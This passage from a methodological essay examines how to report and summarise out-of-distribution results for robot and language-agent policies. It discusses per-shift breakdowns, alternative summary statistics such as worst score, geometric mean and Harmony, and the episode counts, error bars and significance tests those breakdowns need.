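| Changed scene | 7.3 | 47.3 | 74.5 | 27.3 |
| Changed instruction | 23.6 | 66.4 | 80.9 | 14.5 |

A single OOD average would show a gain of 20.9 points and hide how much more the pictures helped with changed scenes than with changed instructions. The extra OOD gain is 17.3 points for scenes and only 4.5 for instructions, a difference of five attempts out of 110 for the latter. The changed scenes also make the instruction more important, because the added objects give the robot more things it could plausibly do, so the larger gain for scenes doesn't mean that the pictures helped mainly with vision.

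The results for individual tasks allow a rough check of whether a policy ignores the instruction, without any new experiment. When several tasks share a scene, such a policy's success rates on those tasks add up to at most 100%, because each attempt can complete only one task.

| Tasks that share a scene | π0 | Fast-WAM | JEPA-WAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over the pear, egg or carrot; familiar scene | 40% | 210% | 230% |
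| Put the pear, egg or carrot on the plate; familiar scene | 80% | 230% | 230% |
| All nine handover and placing tasks; changed scene | 80% | 450% | 640% |

Fast-WAM and JEPA-WAM must have used the instruction. A policy that ignores the instruction could match π0's totals, but so could one that uses the instruction and performs the tasks poorly.

According to the scene descriptions, the familiar scenes with a pear, an egg and a carrot had two toy cars when the task was to hand something over and one when it was to use the plate. A policy could therefore tell the two kinds of task apart by counting cars. The changed scenes contain the same types of object for both kinds of task, so they are a stricter test of whether the robot uses the verb in the instruction.

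### Paraphrases and new behaviours

In *Large Language Models as Generalizable Policies for Embodied Tasks*, Szot, Schwarzer and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train a simulated household robot called LLaRP. LLaRP consists of a frozen language model with small trainable parts that take in images and choose among 70 ready-made skills, such as picking up an apple. After training on 150,000 instructions, it succeeded in 42% of 1,000 unseen tasks. The next best agent, LSTM-Flan, which compresses the instruction into a single vector, succeeded in 25%.

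Szot and colleagues distinguish paraphrases, which ask for behaviour already covered in training, from requests for new behaviour. All nine test sets below also use unfamiliar houses, but these lower scores only slightly, since LLaRP scored 96% in them when given training instructions.

| Test set | Group | LLaRP (%) | LSTM-Flan (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms and changed word order | Paraphrase | 92 | 85 |
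| Situation that implies an object | Paraphrase | 34 | 15 |
| Irrelevant text | Paraphrase | 32 | 5 |
| Object described by its appearance | Paraphrase | 26 | 6 |
| Place described by its location | Paraphrase | 8 | 4 |
| New object | New behaviour | 95 | 83 |
| Three objects instead of two | New behaviour | 47 | 19 |
| "If" instructions | New behaviour | 39 | 10 |
| "All" of an object | New behaviour | 0 | 0 |

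Few of these scores are close to 42%. Synonyms are very easy compared with the other paraphrases, and new objects are very easy compared with the other tests of new behaviour, so these two sets raise their groups' averages. With them, the averages are 38% for paraphrases and 45% for new behaviour, which oddly suggests that doing something new is easier than understanding a rewording. Without them, the averages are 25% and 29%, and the gap is smaller. LLaRP is robust to paraphrases that swap "put" for "stow", but not to those that call an apple a round red fruit.

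The score on "if" instructions needs its own control, an agent that ignores the condition. These instructions name one object to move if the fridge is open and another if it is closed. The fridge is open in half of the episodes, so an agent that always moves the first object could succeed half the time. LLaRP scored 39%, and Szot and colleagues observed that it failed to check the fridge first, so its score is not evidence that it understood "if". They also ran the reverse control, a language model that planned from the instruction without camera images. With text feedback on its location and failed actions, it completed 22% of the unseen tasks.

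*Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* uses stricter scoring. Its agent, SuperIgor, acts in CrafText, an open-ended game world with instructions such as "craft a furnace and then collect wood". An episode succeeds only if the agent achieves the requested goals and no others, so a routine that collects everything fails. SuperIgor succeeded in 21% of episodes with combined goals from training, 20% when the same goals were reworded, and 12% to 17% with new combinations of familiar goals.

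A language model first turns the instruction into a plan in standard phrases, and the reinforcement-learning agent receives only the plan. New wording therefore mostly tests the planner, while new combinations also test the agent. Ignoring the request does not explain the small loss on paraphrases, because that would lower the score.

The paper states that SuperIgor generalises better to unseen goals than an agent trained on human-written plans. That agent's success rate fell from 43% to 22%, a larger drop than SuperIgor's, but it was still higher than SuperIgor's on new combinations. If human-written plans were available, the agent trained on them would be the better choice for new requests.

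### Agents moved to another environment

For agents built on language models, a new environment can change the instructions, the text they read and the actions they can take all at once. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) used four text environments: ALFWorld (household tasks), WebShop (online shopping), Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing a box to a target) and SciWorld (laboratory tasks). They trained an eight-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning in one environment at a time and tested it in all four. The starting model had already been trained to imitate examples from every environment except Sokoban.

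| Trained in | ALFWorld (%) | WebShop (%) | Sokoban (%) | SciWorld (%) | Mean change in the other three (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 | |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 | −6.7 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 | −4.7 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 | −3.7 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 | −2.2 |

Training in any one environment lowered success in all the others. Comparing plain out-of-distribution (OOD) averages would be misleading because each average leaves out a different environment. The model trained in WebShop has the lowest average over the other three, 13.3%, but partly because that average excludes WebShop, where the starting model did best. Relative to the starting model, training in ALFWorld lowered success in the other environments the most.

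Liu and colleagues then added irrelevant text to what the agent reads in training, such as a shopping page on a monitor in a household task. To measure the effect, they divide the total change in OOD scores by the total without the added text. For a version of the model without the imitation stage, they report improvements of 32.6% after training in ALFWorld and 35.5% after training in WebShop. Applying their formula to the scores in the same table gives 19.9% and 22.0%.

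Both figures also combine gains with losses. When the agent was trained in ALFWorld, the added text raised its success rate in WebShop from 15.2% to 23.8% but lowered it in Sokoban from 14.0% to 11.2%. When the agent was trained in WebShop, the text raised its success rate in ALFWorld by 7 points and lowered it in Sokoban by 1.8. Sokoban always has the same goal, so success there is weak evidence of instruction following. The ALFWorld and WebShop scores are more relevant because the agent has to learn from the instruction what the user wants.

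### What "generalises to new language" can mean

The phrase can describe at least four different abilities, and each requires a different comparison.

| Meaning | Scores to report | What an agent that ignores instructions would score |
|---|---|---|
| New wording does not disturb the agent | Original and new wording in the same scenes | The same on both |
| The agent finds a familiar goal in new words | Each kind of rewording, in scenes with several possible tasks | At most 1/k with k equally common tasks |
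| The agent carries out new requests | New combinations and new behaviours, separate from paraphrases | Near zero if the scene also allows a familiar task |
| The agent copes with another environment's language and tasks | Each environment, before and after training | Low, unless the goal there is always the same |

The wording scores in LIBERO-Plus support only the first meaning, except on the Goal suite. JEPA-WAM's changed instructions support the second, and SuperIgor's new combinations support the third.

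Liu, Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning and found different results for the first two meanings. Reinforcement learning had a larger lead on instructions with new wording than on instructions that involved two familiar objects. In the new-wording test, the scene held one object and one plate, so the robot could succeed without reading the instruction, whereas with two objects it had to read which one to move.

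## Alternatives to the plain mean

A researcher who has trained forty versions of an agent with different settings can keep only one. A table of scores by shift type is enough to choose only if one version leads in every column. Otherwise, the researcher needs a rule for weighing a gain in one column against a loss in another, and the simplest is to combine the scores into a single figure. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) collected ten datasets in *WILDS* with distribution shifts from real applications, such as photographs from new wildlife cameras. They defined one score for each dataset so they could tune every training method on a separate set of shifted data.

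A single figure also pools data. In McCallum and colleagues' BabyAI study, each held-out condition on a level had 128 test episodes, while the average over all of them draws on about 3,200. Researchers who commit to one figure in advance also can't choose to emphasize whichever column makes their method look best.

Kirk and colleagues doubt that zero-shot generalisation has a single general measure. They argue that the class of problems is so broad that its objectives may conflict, which is one reason they prefer scores for specific settings, such as visual distractors or sparse rewards. A paper can report both a single figure for choosing between methods and a table of scores by setting that shows where the chosen method does worse. Researchers still have to decide which single figure to use, and the plain mean is only one option.

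### Two agents and seven summaries

*RL-ViGen* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested reinforcement-learning agents under visual changes. Some of the agents controlled a simulated robotic hand in three tasks, which involved a door, a hammer and a pen. These agents worked from camera images and received no instructions, so their results are useful here for the arithmetic but not as evidence about language. They trained in one fixed scene and were then tested with new colours and textures, a moving background with moving light, and a moved camera, each in an easy and a hard version.

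The table shows the success rates that Wibowo and colleagues tabulated for two of the agents. SGQN learns which pixels matter for its decisions and relies mainly on those. PIE-G processes images with a network pretrained on a large collection of photographs.

| Test | SGQN (%) | PIE-G (%) |
|---|---|---|
| New colours, easy | 62 | 65 |
| New colours, hard | 32 | 60 |
| Moving background, easy | 66 | 66 |
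| Moving background, hard | 32 | 56 |
| Moved camera, easy | 73 | 71 |
| Moved camera, hard | 51 | 16 |

PIE-G leads by 28 points under hard colour changes and SGQN by 35 points under hard camera changes, so someone promoting either method could emphasise the shift where it leads. Yuan and colleagues attribute SGQN's camera result to its maps of important pixels, which make it more sensitive to the shapes and relative positions of objects.

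The next table applies seven summaries to these scores. The scores are s₁ to s_T, where T is the number of cells, here six.

| Summary | Calculation | SGQN | PIE-G | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1/T) × Σ sᵢ | 52.7 | 55.7 | PIE-G |
| Worst score | Smallest sᵢ | 32 | 16 | SGQN |
| Geometric mean | (s₁ × s₂ × … × s_T)^(1/T) | 50.0 | 50.4 | PIE-G, barely |
| Median | Middle score, or the mean of the middle two | 56.5 | 62.5 | PIE-G |
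| Interquartile mean | Mean of the middle half of the sorted scores | 54.0 | 62.0 | PIE-G |
| Average rank (lower is better) | (1/T) × Σ rankᵢ | 1.58 | 1.42 | PIE-G |
| Standard deviation (lower is more even) | √[(1/T) × Σ (sᵢ − mean)²] | 16.0 | 18.4 | SGQN |

PIE-G leads on five of the seven summaries, but that count isn't evidence in its favour, because several of the summaries are similar to one another. Its lead is so large on the median and interquartile mean because they give little or no weight to its 16%.

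### Worst scores and weights from use

The worst score is the level that the agent met or exceeded in every condition tested. Developers can raise it only by improving the weakest condition. Koh and colleagues use it mainly for subpopulation shift, in which every group in the test data also appears in training, but in different proportions. On one of their datasets, a standard classifier for detecting toxic online comments was right 92.2% of the time on average. They also scored it separately on toxic and harmless comments mentioning each of eight demographic identities, and the lowest of these scores was 56.0%. A training method that concentrates on whichever group is doing worst raised this to 70.0%.

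For groups that are absent from training, such as new wildlife cameras, Koh and colleagues typically use an average instead of the worst group's score. An agent's OOD tests are more like the new cameras than the familiar groups, because the test conditions were deliberately excluded from training. *WILDS* is therefore only a partial precedent for ranking agents by their worst shift type. The closest case is a dataset of satellite images, scored by accuracy in the worst of five world regions on images from later years than the training data.

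The worst score is noisy because it depends on a single shift type. Across repeated training runs of the comment classifier, the standard deviation was 0.1 points for average accuracy and 3.6 points for the worst-group score. The lowest of several noisy scores also tends to be too low. If an agent truly succeeds 70% of the time under each of eight shift types, and each type is tested with 50 episodes, the lowest observed score will be about 61% on average.

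When every method fails in the same condition, their worst scores don't show which is better. On gSCAN, the 2020 baseline and Qiu and colleagues' model both scored 0% on targets to the south-west, so their worst scores are equal even though they averaged 33% and 60% over the held-out splits.

The worst score also depends on how finely the designer divides the tests. Averaging the easy and hard versions of each visual change gives SGQN 47%, 49% and 62%, and PIE-G 62.5%, 61% and 43.5%. This cuts SGQN's lead on the worst score from 16 points to 3.5, because PIE-G's good result with small camera changes offsets much of its failure with large ones.

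For a dataset of product reviews, Koh and colleagues use the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, which is less strict than using the minimum. A standard classifier scored 53.8% on this measure and 71.9% on average. The measure works well with thousands of reviewers, but with six or eight shift types the 10th percentile is close to the minimum.

Weights can also come from expected use, as in the earlier warehouse example. For a code-completion dataset, Koh and colleagues score only class and method names, because programmers most often ask such a tool to complete those. In the robotic-hand example, suppose that hard camera changes make up a share h of use and the other five conditions divide the rest equally. PIE-G leads SGQN by an average of 10.6 points in those five conditions and trails it by 35 under hard camera changes, so the two agents tie when h is about 23%. SGQN is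 therefore the better choice for a workshop where people often knock the camera, and PIE-G is better for one with a fixed camera.

Weighting each condition by how often it occurs in use gives rare conditions little influence on the average, however badly the agent fails in them. That is reasonable if all failures are about equally serious. If a failure in one condition could injure someone, the weights should also reflect how serious the failures are.

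### The geometric mean

Hafner (2021), in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*, introduced Crafter, a survival game with 22 achievements that range from collecting wood to collecting a diamond. An agent's score is a geometric mean of its success rates:

score = exp[(1/22) × Σ ln(1 + sᵢ)] − 1,

where each sᵢ is a percentage from 0 to 100. Without the added 1, a single success rate of zero would make the whole score zero. *CrafterDojo* (2025), a set of research tools for the game, also defines the score as a geometric mean.

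A geometric mean depends on ratios, so the same gain counts for more from a lower starting point. Raising the success rate for diamonds from 0% to 1% adds about 13 times as much to the sum of logarithms as raising the rate for wood from 90% to 95%. Hafner intended this, because the score is meant to measure how widely an agent explores. For example, Rainbow earned more reward per episode than PPO (5.0 against 4.2, with overlapping margins), but PPO had the higher score (4.6% against 4.3%) because it occasionally collected coal and built stone tools.

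The same property is less useful in a test of robustness. Raising an agent's success rate in larger rooms from 0% to 1% barely helps anyone who needs it to work there. But the geometric mean does penalise a collapse in one condition more than the plain mean does. PIE-G leads SGQN by 3 points on the plain mean but only 0.4 on the geometric mean, because SGQN scores more than three times as high as PIE-G under hard camera changes.

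The added 1 also makes the result depend on the units. If Hafner's formula used rates from 0 to 1 instead of percentages, PIE-G's score would be 54.4%, close to its ordinary mean. A paper that uses this formula should state the scale.

### Medians and interquartile means

The mean can be a poor summary when one task has an extreme score. On Atari games, researchers usually scale scores so that a random agent gets 0 and an average human gets 1. Two of the algorithms examined in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) scored above 50 on a single game, which raised their means over 55 games. Papers often report medians for this reason, but a median can stay the same even if an agent fails on nearly half the tasks. PIE-G's median would still be 62.5% if its success rate were zero under both hard camera changes and hard moving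 backgrounds.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean. They pool the scores of all training runs on all tasks, sort them, discard the lowest and highest quarters, and average the rest. Extreme scores can't dominate this average. It also varies less from one set of runs to the next than the median does, because it uses half of the scores. The 2026 text *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still recommends it.

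The robotic hand has six cells, so the middle half contains three. The figures in the table leave out the lowest and highest scores, give half weight to the next score at each end, and give full weight to the middle two. This excludes PIE-G's score of 16% and increases its lead from 3 points to 8.

The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores pooled across tasks and runs, which is a serious problem whenever the tasks are shift types. Suppose agent C scores 80% under six shift types and 5% under two, while agent D scores 75% under all eight, and each has five training runs. The lowest quarter of agent C's 40 scores is the ten from the two types it can't handle, so the interquartile mean discards the failures that the OOD test was built to find. The interquartile mean is 80% for C and 75% for D, although their plain means are 61% and 75%.

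Pooling more training runs doesn't help, because the runs under a difficult shift all score low. The interquartile mean suits cases where low scores come mostly from bad luck in training, or where a few tasks have enormous scores. Success rates can't exceed 100%, so enormous scores are less of a concern for an OOD average. Researchers with many runs can still use the interquartile mean within each cell to limit the influence of unlucky runs, then combine the cells in another way.

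Agarwal and colleagues also propose a summary that keeps the failures. The optimality gap measures how far an agent falls short of a target γ, with no credit for exceeding it:

optimality gap = (1/T) × Σ max(0, γ − sᵢ).

The optimality gap is the average amount by which scores fall below a chosen target, with scores above the target counted as zero. "Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" applies it to individual runs, but it works the same way for cells in a results table. With a target of 60%, the gap is 10.8 points for SGQN and 8.0 for PIE-G. With a target of 40%, it is 2.7 for SGQN and 4.0 for PIE-G. SGQN has the smaller gap for any target between 16% and 48%. The measure suits applications that need a minimum level of reliability, provided that the target is based on that need and not on the results.

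### Average rank

Researchers calculate an average rank by ranking the methods within each cell and averaging each method's ranks. This avoids comparing scores on different scales, which matters for game scores but much less for success rates. It also discards the size of every difference, so PIE-G's 3-point win under easy colour changes counts as much as SGQN's 35-point win under hard camera changes.

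Agarwal and colleagues' "probability of improvement" is the chance that a run of one method beats a run of another, averaged over tasks. It has the same limitation, but it can expose weak claims. One method's developers had presented it as better than another, but its chance of beating that method on the Procgen video games was only 40% to 50%.

Another fault of average rank is that adding a third method can change the order of the first two. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked language models by accuracy, speed and output length in each of 57 subjects, then averaged the three ranks. On the history questions, adding one model moved Claude-3-Opus from third place to fifth, below GPT-3.5, which it had beaten. The added model was less accurate than all the others, but its speed was between those of Claude-3-Opus and GPT-3.5. Gordienko and colleagues found such reversals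 in 44 of the 57 subjects.

In the robotic-hand results, the order of PIE-G and SGQN also reverses when other agents are added to the ranking, even though neither agent's success rate changes. When only these two are ranked, PIE-G has the better average rank, 1.42 against 1.58. Adding VRL3 and CURL puts SGQN ahead, 1.58 to 1.75. Those two agents almost always fail when colours or backgrounds change, but both beat PIE-G under hard camera changes, where PIE-G drops from second to fourth. Adding the remaining two agents in Wibowo and colleagues' table puts PIE-G ahead again, 1.75 to 1.92.

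Counting wins between pairs of methods avoids this dependence on methods outside the pair, but it can produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Gordienko and colleagues searched combinations of three measures and found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. They also prove that cycles can't occur if the rankings share certain structures. One such structure was present across all subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they checked. Shift types can take the place of measures in this analysis, so researchers who want to rank agents by pairwise wins should first check for cycles.

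### Profiles and spread

A performance profile shows the share of cells in which a method reaches each possible threshold τ:

P(τ) = (number of cells with sᵢ ≥ τ) / T.

At a threshold of 30%, P is 6/6 for SGQN and 5/6 for PIE-G. At 50%, P is 4/6 for SGQN and 5/6 for PIE-G. Because the curves cross, SGQN is better for someone who needs modest success in every condition, and PIE-G is better for someone who needs at least 50% in as many conditions as possible. The choice would be easier if one curve were never below the other, but Agarwal and colleagues found that this rarely happens on benchmarks with many tasks, so they still recommend single-number summaries alongside the curves.

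A performance profile includes every score but doesn't show which shift type each score came from. An agent that scores 90% with new objects and 20% with new wording has the same curve as an agent with those scores reversed. The curve is useful for fifty Atari games, where a table would be tiring to read. For six or eight shift types, a table is just as compact and shows which types the agent failed on.

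The simplest addition to a mean is the standard deviation across shift types, which gives 52.7 ± 16.0 for SGQN and 55.7 ± 18.4 for PIE-G. PIE-G's larger standard deviation suggests that its results are less even, but it doesn't show that one of its scores is 16% and the other five are at least 56%. Readers may also mistake the figure after the ± sign for uncertainty between training runs, so a paper should state what that figure measures.

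A small spread does not by itself make an agent better. SVEA, another agent in the same study, has a standard deviation of only 11.9 points, but it scored lower than SGQN on all six tests. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean combines the two into one number, but the ranking then depends on the multiple. PIE-G leads if the multiple is 1, and SGQN leads if it is 1.3 or more.

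### Measuring whether an average is representative

*The Flaw of Averages* proposes reporting the average with a second number, Harmony, that measures how well the average represents a benchmark's subdomains. A list of subdomain scores shows where a model is strong or weak, but the paper argues that such a list doesn't directly measure whether the average is representative and is hard to compare across benchmarks.

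The calculation starts with the accuracy aᵢ in each of k subdomains, each subdomain's share wᵢ of the questions, and the weighted mean accuracy μ. It then gives each subdomain a closeness Kᵢ, which is 1 if its accuracy equals the mean and approaches 0 as the two move apart:

Kᵢ = exp[−((aᵢ − μ)/b)²].

The scale b depends on how widely the accuracies typically vary, with a minimum of 2 percentage points. Multiplying each closeness by the subdomain's share and rescaling so that the results sum to one gives pᵢ = wᵢKᵢ / Σ wⱼKⱼ. Harmony is the entropy of these values, divided by its largest possible value:

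Harmony = −(1/ln k) × Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

Harmony equals 1 when all subdomains have the same size and accuracy, and is near 0 when a single subdomain has nearly all the weight. With equal weights, harmony for the robotic-hand scores is 0.94 for SGQN and 0.65 for PIE-G, so the mean describes PIE-G's results less well than SGQN's. Harmony shows the uneven profile more clearly than the standard deviation does.

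*The Flaw of Averages* applies the measure to 36 language models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, and finds the subdomains by grouping questions for which a model predicts similar answers. Removing near-duplicate questions barely changed accuracy on benchmarks with high Harmony, such as the reading test BoolQ, but changed it substantially on benchmarks with low Harmony, such as the medical test PubMedQA. The low-Harmony benchmarks also lost a larger share of their questions, which could explain some of the difference, and the paper examines this possibility. Harmony also rose steadily in the later stages of two models' pretraining while their average accuracy changed only slightly, so a model's strengths can become more evenly spread with little effect on its average score.

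Harmony is an incomplete measure of robustness. An agent that fails every test gets a perfect score of 1. Halving every score's distance from the mean leaves Harmony unchanged unless b reaches its minimum, because b grows with the spread of the scores. Harmony also falls when one subdomain has most of the questions, even if accuracy is the same everywhere. The paper recommends using it as a supplement to accuracy and to results by subdomain. A designer who already has a list of shift types can apply the formula to them without clustering.

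### A minimum report

All of these summaries discard something that a reader may need, but readers can calculate any of them from the cell scores. A paper that reports an averaged OOD score should therefore include at least:

- the score and number of episodes for every combination of level and shift type;
- the weights behind the average;
- ID scores for the same methods and levels;
- one summary, chosen before the results were known;
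- the name and score of each method's worst shift type.

A column for each shift is not enough for the first item, because the score in a column can also be an average. Each of the six robotic-hand scores, for instance, averages results from the door, hammer and pen tasks.

Readers can't easily reconstruct ID scores that a paper leaves out. Wibowo and colleagues had to estimate the agents' scores under training conditions by digitising published learning curves, which gave about 89% for SGQN and 86% for PIE-G. Papers should report ID scores beside OOD scores rather than only a relative drop. For example, under easy colour changes, an agent called SRM lost only 12% of its training score while PIE-G lost 24%, but PIE-G still succeeded more often (65% to 59%).

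If resources allow, a second ID comparison can separate the effect of a test's novelty from the effect of its difficulty. For several of their datasets, Koh and colleagues trained another model on a mixture that included data from the test conditions, then ran both models on the same test set. On the satellite images, the model trained on the mixture scored 48.6% in its worst region, compared with 32.3% for the original model. The gap can't be due to harder images, since both models were tested on the same ones. For an agent tested on red boxes, the equivalent comparison is with a second agent whose training included red boxes.

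The summary has to be fixed in advance because the choice can change which method ranks first. Benchmark designers are best placed to choose it, as Hafner did for Crafter, since they usually have no new method to promote. If authors later find a better summary, they can add it, but they should still report the original.

For the robotic hand, the text beside the table could be very short. With equal weights on the six tests, PIE-G averages 55.7%, down from about 86% in training, and SGQN averages 52.7%, down from about 89%. PIE-G's worst result is 16%, under hard camera changes, and SGQN's is 32%, under both hard colour changes and hard moving backgrounds.

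## How many episodes and training runs a breakdown needs

A breakdown divides the test episodes among many cells, so each score is noisier than the overall average. In McCallum and colleagues' BabyAI study, an agent's overall OOD score is based on about 3,200 episodes, while its score on one level under one shift type would be based on 128. If two agents both succeed about half the time, chance can easily move the measured difference between them by 2.5 points over 3,200 episodes and by 12 points over 128.

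A breakdown with many cells can mislead readers as badly as an average can, because some cells will show striking figures by chance. Suppose a method truly gains 5 points in each of 25 cells, with 128 episodes per agent in each. On average, the highest measured gain will be about 17 points and the lowest about −7. The method would seem to help greatly in one condition and do harm in another, although its effect is the same everywhere.

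### The margin on one difference

If an agent succeeds with probability p in each of n independent episodes, the standard error of its success rate is

SE = √[p(1 − p)/n].

This is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one. For the difference between two agents tested on separate episodes, the squared errors add up:

SE(A − B) = √[SE(A)² + SE(B)²].

On a BabyAI level with three held-out conditions of 128 episodes each, each agent has 384 episodes. Near 50% success, the standard error is 2.6 points for each agent and 3.6 points for the difference between two agents. The 95% margin on that difference is 1.96 times its standard error, or about 7 points.

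McCallum and colleagues make eight comparisons on each of eight levels between variants that use feedback and baselines that don't. Of the 64 OOD differences, 52 are no larger than this margin. Chance alone would put about three of the 64 outside it, so the 12 larger differences are probably not all noise. The two largest, −24.07 on GoToLocal and +23.70 on GoToObj, are more than six standard errors from zero. The margin is approximate for the other levels, which can have two or four held-out conditions and give partial credit. Partial-credit scores vary less than all-or-nothing scores with the same average, so the true margins for these levels may be smaller.

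In both comparisons where the difference fell outside the margin, the agent had trained with feedback but received a fixed, random placeholder during the test. When McCallum and colleagues gave the same agents real feedback at test time, the GoToLocal score rose by 21.96 points and the GoToObj score fell by 20.31. The scores were then 2.11 points below and 3.39 points above their respective baselines, both well within the margin. The placeholder therefore explains the GoToLocal loss better than poor training does.

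Checking whether two agents' confidence intervals overlap is too strict a test of whether the agents differ. With 384 episodes each, two agents near 50% have intervals of ±5 points, which overlap until the scores are 10 points apart. But a gap of 8 points is already outside the margin of error for a difference. In *AnyRank*, which presents a method for ranking robot policies, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026) note that comparing intervals tends to leave many ties that a direct test would resolve.

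Testing both agents on the same seeds narrows the margin further, because a hard room is then hard for both. Let b be the share of episodes in which only A succeeds and c the share in which only B does. The difference in success rates is b − c, and its standard error is

SE = √[(b + c − (b − c)²)/n].

If two equally good agents run on the same 384 episodes and get different results in 20% of them, the margin of error on the difference in their success rates is 4.5 points, instead of 7 with separate episodes. In Wang and colleagues' 1,800 pick-and-place tests, the added module turned 82 failures into successes and 59 successes into failures, a gain of 1.3 points. The paired margin is also 1.3 points, compared with 3.1 for separate episodes, so the gain is at the edge of what chance could produce. Readers can make this calculation only if a paper reports how often the agents' results differed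 or publishes the result for each seed.

### What an error bar covers

More test episodes give a better estimate of how good one trained agent is. A claim about a training method also has to allow for the luck of each training run, since the same method can produce a better or worse agent from a different random start. If a method's true success rate varies between runs with standard deviation σ, and researchers test R agents on n episodes each, the standard error of the method's average is

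SE = √[σ²/R + p(1 − p)/(R × n)].

The table shows some examples with σ = 5 points and success near 50%.

| Trained agents | Episodes per agent | Standard error from episodes alone | Standard error for the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 384 | 2.6 points | 5.6 points |
| 1 | 3,840 | 0.8 points | 5.1 points |
| 5 | 77 | 2.5 points | 3.4 points |

Spreading the original number of episodes over five agents makes the method's score much more precise than running ten times as many episodes with one agent, which barely improves it. Pooling all the episodes from one agent and reporting the third column would make the score look two to six times as precise as it is.

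The BabyAI tables have no error bars. Every OOD difference on GoToObj is a multiple of 1/384, up to rounding, which suggests that McCallum and colleagues trained one agent per variant. If the standard deviation between runs were more than about 8 points, a 24-point difference between two single agents would be hard to distinguish from chance. Adding Rule Feedback, Task Feedback or both to the return-to-go raised the OOD score on GoToObj by 16 to 24 points, but all three gains use the same baseline agent, so an unlucky training run for that agent would make all three too large.

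Error bars in the robot studies account for different sources of variation. Zhang and colleagues report that their best policy averaged 40.2% over 1,500 physical trials, with a 95% interval of 37.7% to 42.7%. This interval accounts for the finite number of trials, but not for variation between training runs. It also treats the trials as independent, although the survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that shared set-ups and operators can make robot trials resemble one another.

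If results within each run of 20 trials had a correlation of only 0.05, the confidence interval would be about 1.4 times as wide. A breakdown by shift type would have 300 trials per policy for each shift. The margin of error on a difference between two policies would then be at most 8 points, compared with the best policy's average lead of 21 points.

Kachaev and colleagues report success rates over 128 seeds with standard deviations of 1 to 3 points. With one episode per seed, the standard error would be 4.4 points at a success rate near 50%, so it is unclear what their standard deviations measure. Liu and colleagues report standard deviations over three seeds, but don't state whether each seed was a new training run or a new set of test episodes for the same agent.

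The choice of shift types adds uncertainty that none of these error bars include. In Liu and colleagues' 15 tests, reinforcement learning beats supervised fine-tuning by an average of 20.6 points, with a standard deviation of 11.8 across tests. If the tests were a random sample of possible shifts, the average gain over all such shifts would have a margin of error of 6.5 points, and the measured gain on one new shift could plausibly fall between −6 and +47. This range is only a rough guide, because designers choose their tests by hand and some are near-copies, such as the faint and strong versions of the same texture.

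A claim about the 15 listed tests doesn't need to include this uncertainty, but a claim about unfamiliar conditions in general does. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, similarly distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider set of questions they represent.

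### Testing whether gains differ

Researchers often test each cell for a significant gain and conclude that a method works only in the cells that pass. The medical paper *Statistical aspects of prognostic factor studies in oncology* (1994) warns against this, because tests on small subsets have little power to detect an effect. It recommends testing the difference between the effects directly.

The success rates in Liu and colleagues' texture tests are multiples of 1/192, which fits three seeds of 64 episodes. Counting only episode noise, RL's gain is 11.4 points (standard error 4.2) under the faint texture and 7.3 points (standard error 5.0) under the strong one. Only the first gain is significant at the 5% level. But the gains differ by 4.1 points (standard error 6.5), so there is no evidence that the stronger texture reduces RL's advantage.

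The same calculation shows a clear difference between the gains for the robot's starting pose (45.8 points) and an unseen table (12.5 points). The difference is 33.3 points, with a standard error of 5.9. The four success rates used to calculate it have reported deviations of 5.2, 6.4, 5.1 and 3.4 points. The standard error is the square root of the sum of the squared deviations, each divided by three for the three seeds.

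That figure is probably slightly low. The smallest nonzero deviations in the tables match a formula that divides by the number of seeds instead of by one less than that number, and correcting this gives 7.3. Episode noise alone would give 6.1. A standard deviation from three values is also a rough estimate, and the true one could be from half to six times as large. Even so, the difference is more than four standard errors from zero. If the seeds are separate training runs, it would be better to calculate the difference between the two gains within each run and measure how much that difference varies across runs.

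To test all the gains at once, let gᵢ be the gain in cell i, SEᵢ its standard error, and ḡ the average gain with each cell weighted by 1/SEᵢ². Then

Q = Σ (gᵢ − ḡ)²/SEᵢ².

If the true gains were all equal, Q would average one less than the number of cells, and for 15 cells it would exceed 23.7 only 5% of the time. Q for Liu and colleagues' tests is about 94 when only episode noise is counted, so the gains clearly differ. Most of that Q comes from the tests with a new starting pose and a moving object. Without those two tests, Q is about 21, which is the 5% threshold for 13 cells. The other gains might therefore all be close to 17 points, although dropping the two largest gains after seeing the results makes the rest look more alike.

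Whether two gains differ can also depend on the scale used to measure them. An increase from 40% to 60% is twice as large in percentage points as one from 80% to 90%, but both multiply the odds of success by 2.25. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* discusses this problem in clinical trials. This problem doesn't affect the comparison above, because RL multiplied the odds of success by about 7.7 for the starting pose and 2.1 for the table.

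### Correcting for many comparisons

A test at the 5% significance level gives a false alarm one time in 20 when there is no effect. With 15 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. With 25, it is 72%. The Bonferroni correction limits the overall chance to 5% by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, m. Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee and can find more effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

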